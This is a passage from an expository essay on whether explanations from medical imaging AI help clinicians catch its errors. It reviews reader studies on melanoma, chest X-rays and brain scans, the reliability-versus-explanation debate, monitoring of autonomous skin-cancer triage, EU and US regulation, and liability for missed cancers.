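The clinicians accepted 63% of the system's wrong diagnoses without explanations and 68% with them. The increase was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9, so if the explanations helped clinicians catch errors at all, the effect was probably small.

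The clinicians also did not trust the system less when it described its evidence as weak. Average trust was 6.95 for the certain predictions and 6.96 for the uncertain ones. When the clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if the system named the same features that the clinician had chosen in the first phase. This is reasonable if the two judgements are independent, but if the same misleading feature led both to the wrong diagnosis, the explanation makes the clinician more confident in a mistake.

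The order of the phases also makes the results harder to interpret. Most of the clinicians had already judged the same lesions twice before they saw the explanations, and familiarity alone might have made them more accurate or confident. No comparison group judged the lesions a third time without explanations.

### The eye-tracking study

The same research group found a clearer benefit in a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). They tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as each judged 16 images, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the system's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when it also gave explanations, a statistically significant difference.

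The researchers suggest that the result was better because the new system was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation, and because the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. The dermatologists also seem to have looked at the explanations. When they agreed with the system, their eyes paused an average of 16.7 times per image with explanations and 14.2 times without. When they disagreed, the figures were 22.7 and 19.6. Part of the increase may be due to the extra material on the screen.

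The explanation was less closely tied to the diagnosis than in the first study, though. To improve accuracy, the researchers gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features. A dermatologist could still check the named feature, but it no longer determined the diagnosis.

The dermatologists' higher accuracy with explanations does not show that they caught more of the system's errors. The 25 who used a dedicated eye tracker instead of a webcam made 400 judgements without explanations and 400 with them. About 336 were correct without explanations and 345 with them, while the number that agreed with the system rose from 342 to 355. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, these totals imply that, with explanations, these dermatologists followed about 11 more of the system's correct answers and caught about two fewer of its errors. Such small differences could be due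 to chance, but they fit the pattern in the invented example of 100 lesions.

### Heat maps from biased models

The melanoma studies used systems that made ordinary mistakes. In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would keep clinicians from being misled by deliberately biased models.

The Hospitalist describes a study of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an AI model's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician saw three cases with a standard model and three with a biased one.

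Accuracy without AI was 73%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians lost 11 points with the biased model, and heat maps reduced that loss by about two. The difference was not statistically significant, so the maps may have helped slightly or not at all. Clinicians who saw them still did much worse than clinicians without AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall with heat maps in a discussion of how explanations can be counterproductive, but the fall was larger without them, so the experiment does not show that the maps caused the harm.

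Many participants may not have known what to look for. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased. Jabbour said in a University of Michigan statement that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

### Boxes and typical examples

In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. They recruited 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool, which the researchers described as about as good as an expert. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two, chosen at random.

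Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition to compare with the patient's. The table shows how often they reached the correct diagnosis:

| AI advice | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians did better with boxes than with examples when the advice was right. When it was wrong, about three quarters of their diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation, and the small difference between the two was not significant. Physicians also accepted advice more quickly with boxes, taking about 20 seconds compared with 23 for examples, whether the advice was right or wrong.

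The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how confident the physicians felt or how useful they found the advice. Developers who choose explanations by asking clinicians what they find helpful could therefore miss these effects on diagnosis. In an RSNA press release, Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, warned radiologists against relying too much on the computer because "AI is not always right".

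No group received the advice without an explanation, so the study cannot show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. Some of the X-rays were also hard to read, so the wrong advice does not account for every mistake. Physicians identified a rib fracture only about half the time even when the AI correctly pointed it out.

### Brain scans and other recent studies

Most research on explanations in medical AI does not test their effects this carefully. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (about 16%) as having a low risk of bias.

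In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. SmoothGrad did best on brain scans when Siegel's group tested it against known answers, so an unsuitable heat map is less likely to explain this result.

Findings about neurosurgeons reading MRI scans may not apply to neurologists diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, who also rely on memory tests and the patient's history. Xue's study of dementia does not show whether explanations help neurologists catch errors, because the neurologists in it never saw the model's answers.

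Results from other medical tasks are mixed. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 28 clinicians varying amounts of explanation for breast cancer diagnoses and found that more explanation did not always improve trust or performance. Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, tested explanations from large language models on radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A language model's written reasoning is very different from a CNN's heat map, but the study suggests that the form of an explanation can affect over-reliance.

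There is also some evidence that explanations can expose mistakes. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied people without medical training as they interpreted radiology reports. When they and the AI had both been wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's answer moved them towards the correct one. The researchers think the explanations made people reflect on their own judgement. Clinicians may react differently, since they can draw on more knowledge to make sense of a bad explanation.

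### Reader studies and real clinics

Half of the lesions in the melanoma studies were melanomas, but cancer is much rarer among urgent referrals, which changes the kind of error clinicians have to catch. In the earlier example of 1,000 referrals, the system raised 564 false alarms and missed three cancers. A dermatologist in that clinic would often practise overriding false alarms but would rarely see a missed cancer, the more dangerous error. A study with equal numbers of melanomas and moles cannot show how alert she would be to a missed cancer.

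Clinical systems may also be wrong in ways that reader studies don't reproduce. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* examined the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The AI's label matched the final pathology diagnosis in only 28.6% of cases. The paper suggests this is partly because missing a melanoma is so dangerous that such a system may label a lesion melanoma even when it estimates the chance at only 5%. The dermatologist sees the label but not the probability. With experience she might learn to discount such labels, but reader-study participants who see only 15 or 16 images have little chance to learn this.

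Mistakes in a reader study harm nobody, and participants cannot examine the patient or order another test. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because clinicians with real patients may be more careful and have more information to challenge a wrong answer, but they may also be tired or in a hurry.

Practice in reading explanations might help too. Chanda's participants had only a short video on how the explanations worked. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more dermoscopy experience gained slightly more from explanations, but the 2025 study, which measured years in dermatology instead, found no such relationship.

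Prospective studies could settle some of these questions, but they have often examined only accuracy. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared ADAE, the open-source melanoma system, with dermatologists at several German centres. The study did not test explanations or measure how the system affected the dermatologists' decisions.

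### Whether better explanations would work

Supporters of interpretable outputs can reply that these experiments tested poor explanations, such as heat maps, which do not name the feature the network used. Jabbour herself told Michigan Medicine that much work remains to develop better explanation tools, and her group suggested that text might work better than images. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) supports this reply by citing a survey by Fok and Weld, who found that explanations rarely make a person and an AI together better than either alone unless the explanations help the person verify the answer.

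The reply is a fair objection to Jabbour's experiment, although developers commonly use explanations of this kind. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers on skin cancer systems. The reply is less convincing against Chanda's 2024 study, where the system named features from a list that dermatologists had approved, showed where they were, and based its diagnosis on them. Clinicians could check each feature, yet they accepted at least as many wrong diagnoses as before. Prinster's boxes were also clear, because radiologists had prepared them. But no real network produced the advice, so the boxes could not have revealed that a network was using a ruler or an ink mark.

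Even a correct explanation may fail to expose an error. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of chest X-rays, separates the quality of an explanation from the correctness of the AI's answer. When the answer is wrong, it calls a poor explanation "revealing", because it gives the clinician a reason for doubt, and a good one "misleading". Suppose a harmless mole has grey patterns and thick, branching lines, and a system like Chanda's cites these features when it calls the mole a melanoma. The dermatologist checks for both features, finds them and agrees. The explanation is faithful and accurate, but it makes the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

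Explanations that name features are more likely to help when the clinician can see the error, as when a system reports a blue-white veil and the dermatologist sees only glare. These experiments therefore count against the fifth premise as a general claim about clinicians, but it may still hold for visible errors. Testing this would require a network known to use a visible cue such as ink, a faithful explanation that identifies the cue, and clinicians trained to look for it.

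## Who answers for the diagnosis, and whether testing can replace explanation

The argument for interpretable outputs assumes that the clinician is responsible for the decision and so must be able to judge the network's output. This could mean that a dermatologist must judge whether a score of 0.82 is right for a particular mole, or only whether the network is reliable enough on similar patients for her to give its score some weight.

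Doctors often trust a test result because the test is generally reliable. A doctor who receives a high potassium result relies on the laboratory's quality control instead of checking the test's chemistry, and she orders another sample if the result doesn't fit the patient. Several philosophers and medical researchers argue that strong evidence of reliability should be enough to justify relying on a CNN too.

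### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London, who compares opaque networks with drugs, set out an influential version of the argument. He grants that people rightly expect some experts to explain their decisions. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors rarely know that much. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works.

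London adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. Researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene and retinol early because participants who took them had more lung cancer and more deaths.

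London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where doctors don't fully understand the causes, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because doctors can follow its reasoning, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have needless tests. The transparent PanCan formula for lung nodules, for example, raised many more false alarms than the opaque Radboud network.

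But London's argument sets a high standard for testing. He wants hospitals to use each system only for the task it has been validated for. He also wants tests on several datasets, prospective trials against usual care that measure outcomes important to patients, and regular audits afterwards. Sybil and the Radboud network still needed prospective trials in 2025, so his argument did not yet justify relying on either. The qXR software for chest X-rays went through a randomised trial, which found no significant benefit.

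The comparison with drugs is weakest once the trial is over. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, although patients respond to it differently. A CNN depends on images from local cameras and scanners, which a hospital can replace without changing the network. The company may also update the network. London's answer is to keep testing, but this works well only when somebody notices the change.

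London also discusses a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It rated those with asthma as less likely to die than others, and in the data they had died less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the score to decide who could go home would have endangered them. He says the mistake would be using the score for a task it had not been validated for. But accuracy tests had not exposed the danger. Rich Caruana and colleagues noticed the pattern because a readable model trained on the same data had learned it as an explicit rule. An explanation can therefore help developers decide what to test, even if doctors don't need one when treating patients.

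### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, question whether explanations can justify trust at all. Suppose a program produces a heat map to explain a network's answer. The dermatologist has to believe that the program describes the network correctly, but she can't see how the program works either. A second program that explained the first would leave her with the same problem.

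They propose "computational reliabilism" instead. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that is right most of the time, even if nobody can see inside the process. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability. Developers can check the program against known solutions and real data, and can test whether its results are artefacts of how they built it. Hospitals can look at its record of successes and failures elsewhere, and experts can assess the program.

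The objection to explanations is weaker than it looks, because researchers can test an explanation method just as they can test a network. Siegel's group did this by checking heat maps against brain regions known in advance. If a good record can justify trust in an opaque network, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation method. Some explanations don't even need an extra program, since in a concept bottleneck model a doctor can add up the contributions of the named features herself. Durán and Jongsma say that their account does not require transparency, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

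A larger difficulty is that a network can be reliable for most patients but unreliable for some. Suppose 90% of lesions are of common types, which a system classifies with 99% accuracy, and 10% are of a rare type, which it classifies with 60% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, but that figure is misleading for a patient with the rare type. Researchers can report accuracy separately by skin type, body site or camera, but each group then contains fewer cases. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies by place, and cite IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was not equally reliable at hospitals in New York and Copenhagen. Such failures are one reason Grote objects to opacity.

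Durán and Jongsma also deny that a reliable result settles what to do. If an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, though both put the baby's safety first. They conclude that doctors should not follow even a reliable system blindly and must remain involved in the decision. Their view therefore supports a dermatologist who takes an opaque score into account, but not a service that discharges patients without review. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss the gap between believing a result and being justified in acting on it in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and still see reasons for fear.

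### False understanding

Other critics argue that requiring explanations could do harm. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods cannot reliably explain a network's answer for an individual patient. People want explanations mainly to build trust and detect bias, and the researchers think thorough internal and external validation does both more directly. They therefore advise against making explanations a condition of clinical use. However, *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

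The tests of heat maps support the claim about individual patients, but validation doesn't show which patients a network gets wrong either. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that explanation methods also help people keep control of these systems, which clinical validation alone cannot guarantee.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues, like Rudin, distinguish readable models from opaque ones with explanations added afterwards. These added explanations may not give the reasons that produced the diagnosis. Users then gain what the researchers call "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the system works.

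The researchers add that changing a few pixels can produce a quite different explanation, and that a wrong explanation could mislead people investigating a mistake. They compare medical AI with drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug but trust it because the FDA has approved it and other experts use it.

Many AI devices already on sale also fare badly in this comparison. Babic and colleagues point out that most of those cleared in the United States by 2021 had used the FDA's 510(k) pathway. On this pathway, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. The researchers want more trials for riskier devices, including tests of how well each system performs when its intended users operate it.

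Their criticism doesn't apply to readable models, and in some cases they would require such models. If a system's predictions of kidney damage determined who received scarce dialysis machines, they would accept some loss of accuracy so that patients could know the rules. They also recommend letting users change the input and see how the output changes. The dermatologist with the mole that scored 0.82, for example, could photograph it again without glare and see whether the score fell.

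Supporters of explanations also need evidence from trials. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) reports that few prospective studies have examined whether explanations improve diagnosis or reduce errors.

### Grounds for contesting a diagnosis

Patients may want to challenge a diagnosis, and a right to say "I disagree" is of little use to someone who knows nothing about how the hospital reached it. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, therefore argue for "effective contestability". They list thirteen pieces of information that a hospital should be able to give a patient who contests a diagnosis, which fall into four groups:

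| What the patient may contest | Information she needs | Can the maker of an opaque CNN supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of her data | The types of data and where they came from | Yes |
| Bias | The training data, who labelled them, and tests for bias | Yes |
| Performance | The system's accuracy, how researchers measured it, the key inputs behind the diagnosis, the alternatives, and what would lead to a new decision | Partly |
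| Division of labour | What the system did, what the staff did, and who is responsible | Yes |

Ploug and Holm say these requirements would not reduce the accuracy of any system, because they barely constrain how it reaches its answers. The requirement to name the key inputs is the exception. When the input is a photograph, the patient would learn little from being told that it was the key input. To name the decisive feature within it, the company would need a faithful explanation, which heat maps often fail to provide.

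Much of what patients want to know has little to do with how a network works internally. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, suggest that a patient may ask how good the system is, why the doctor followed its recommendation, or why a neighbour with the same symptoms received a different diagnosis. A heat map does not help with any of these questions, but a doctor can answer the first with test results and the second by giving her own reasons.

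This partly supports the reliability view, but only if there is a doctor to ask. It also leaves out the patient who wants to know why her own mole is considered harmless. Ploug (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, considers a remedy that does not require explaining the network. Another clinician can examine the mole and give their own reasons.

### When nobody reviews the answer

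When DERM is used autonomously, a benign label takes a patient off the urgent pathway without review, so the premise that a clinician answers for the decision does not hold. Supporters of interpretable outputs may conclude that hospitals should not use DERM in this way. Supporters of the reliability view may reply that an explanation would be pointless because no clinician would read it. The hospital could send the explanation to the patient, but she probably could not judge whether the mesh in her mole was really regular.

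The patient's safety depends first on the evidence from trials and earlier use. The hospital can use this evidence to estimate how many cancers DERM will miss, but the estimate is imprecise for rare cancers and may not hold for a new camera or a different group of patients. The hospital therefore has to monitor the system, which is harder than it sounds.

In the earlier example of 1,000 referrals with 60 cancers, a new camera that lowered the system's sensitivity from 95% to 90% would raise the expected number of missed cancers from three to six. A system that still had a sensitivity of 95% would miss six or more about 8% of the time, so one hospital could not be sure that anything had changed. Over 10,000 referrals, the expected number would rise from 30 to 60, far more than chance would explain, but the hospital might not learn of the missed cancers for years.

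Checking a random sample of discharged lesions can easily miss the cancers among them. The system in the example cleared 379 lesions, three of which were cancers. If a dermatologist reviewed one cleared lesion in ten, there would be a 73% chance that her sample included none of the three.

The hospital can quickly see whether the share of patients discharged has changed. If the share jumped from 38% to 50% after the camera was replaced, a few hundred patients would be enough to show that something was wrong, and the hospital could stop autonomous discharge while it investigated. But the fall in sensitivity from 95% to 90% would add only three discharges per 1,000 referrals, too few for this check to detect. Monitoring therefore works best when many hospitals pool their results and follow patients for a long time.

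The evidence for patients with black or brown skin is too limited to rely on in this way, so NICE requires a healthcare professional to read their images as well. She makes her own diagnosis from the images, so she does not need an explanation of DERM's answer. Her review helps only when she recognises a cancer that DERM missed.

The last safeguard is telling the patient to come back if the lesion changes. This can catch a missed melanoma that grows or darkens, but only if she notices the change, and a reassuring result may make her slower to return.

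Explanations could still be useful here, though to the company's engineers rather than to clinicians. When monitoring reveals missed cancers, the engineers could use heat maps or edited images to look for a cue the cases share. They could then test the suspected cue on new photographs.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets out duties for high-risk systems. AI medical devices count as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess them, as it does for DERM and qXR when companies sell them in the EU. The Act does not govern the NHS's use of DERM in England.

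Article 13 is mainly about how the device performs. The manufacturer must state the device's purpose, accuracy and known limitations and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The system must also be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Ploug and Holm treat this as a demand for explainability. But the article requires information that helps explain an output only "where applicable", so a manufacturer could arguably comply by stating what each label means and how often it is wrong.

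Article 14 requires human oversight suited to the system's risks and degree of autonomy. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own over-reliance on it, and disregard or reverse its output. The article does not require a person to approve every diagnosis.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, including the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. But it applies to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. Diagnostic devices are high-risk under Annex I instead, so Article 86 generally does not cover them.

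Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new date for AI systems in medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Devices already on the market by then will come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities.

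The duties may also change before they apply. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* explains that the amendment limits some AI Act requirements where medical device law already gives equivalent or better protection. The European Commission must settle the details by 2 August 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for these products.

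Data protection law may offer more to a patient whom a computer discharges. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and removal from an urgent cancer pathway probably qualifies. The patient can ask for human intervention, contest the decision and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". UK law contains similar safeguards.

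In February 2025, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that such information must include an intelligible explanation of how the company had used the person's data to reach the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. That is easy to do for income or age, but the data in a photograph of a mole are pixels, and courts have yet to decide what a hospital would have to show.

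### What US law requires

In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should tell users about a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, and about its logic "when available".

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions can fall outside the definition of a medical device if it explains its recommendations well enough for a professional to review their basis independently. The software must be designed so that she does not have to rely mainly on its advice. A program that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and patient data behind the recommendation might qualify.

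This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026, but it cannot remove this exclusion, which is in the statute. A CNN that analyses mole photographs or CT scans therefore remains a medical device, however well its output is explained.

Three of these rules call for an explanation of a particular answer, but only the GDPR is likely to cover a CNN that reads medical images, and only when no person reviews the answer. The others are mainly about how a device performs and how people oversee it:

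| Rule | Information about performance | Explanation of one answer | Does it cover a CNN that reads medical images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Required | Supporting information where applicable | From August 2028, mainly for new or significantly changed devices |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must understand the limits | Overseers must be able to interpret the output | As for Article 13 |
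| AI Act, Article 86 | Not required | Required on request | Generally not |
| GDPR | Not the main concern | Required on request for significant automated decisions | Probably, if no person reviews the answer |
| FDA transparency principles | Recommended | Recommended when the logic is available | Yes, but they are voluntary |
| US decision-support exemption | Part of what a professional may need to see | A condition of the exemption | No |

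### Who is liable for a missed cancer

Courts have had few chances to decide who is liable when a doctor follows or overrides a diagnostic network, so for now lawyers have to apply the general rules of negligence. Under these rules, a doctor is not liable simply because her decision to follow or override the network turned out to be wrong.

When a doctor in England is accused of negligence, the court asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported what she did (Bolam, 1957) and whether their view withstands logical analysis (Bolitho, 1997). A dermatologist who overrides a correct melanoma label because the mole looks regular in every respect may be wrong without being negligent. The software's answer is unlikely to excuse her if she accepts a benign label despite obvious signs of melanoma in the photograph. The NHS trust that employs her is usually liable for any negligence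 in either case.

US states apply their own versions of a similar standard, and a jury often decides whether the doctor met it. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it than if the system had missed it too. If real juries react the same way, radiologists have a legal reason to follow up the system's findings even when they doubt them.

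A patient may also sue the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and does not require the patient to prove negligence. She must still show that the product was defective, and a single missed cancer doesn't establish that, because even a good system misses some. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once she shows that it is likely, so a network's opacity may help her case. In England, it is unclear whether software on its own counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

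In the United States, the type of FDA review affects whether patients can sue a device's manufacturer. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that full premarket approval blocks most claims under state law that a device was unsafe. In 1996 it had allowed such claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) pathway, which most AI devices have used.

When a system discharges a patient without review, no clinician has made a decision that a court could assess. The patient would have to sue the manufacturer over the device, or the hospital over how it chose, used and monitored the system. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses the systems cause. IDx, whose test for diabetic eye disease became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system authorised by the FDA in 2018, said it would do so. The policy is not law, and a court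 could still divide the blame between the company and the hospital.
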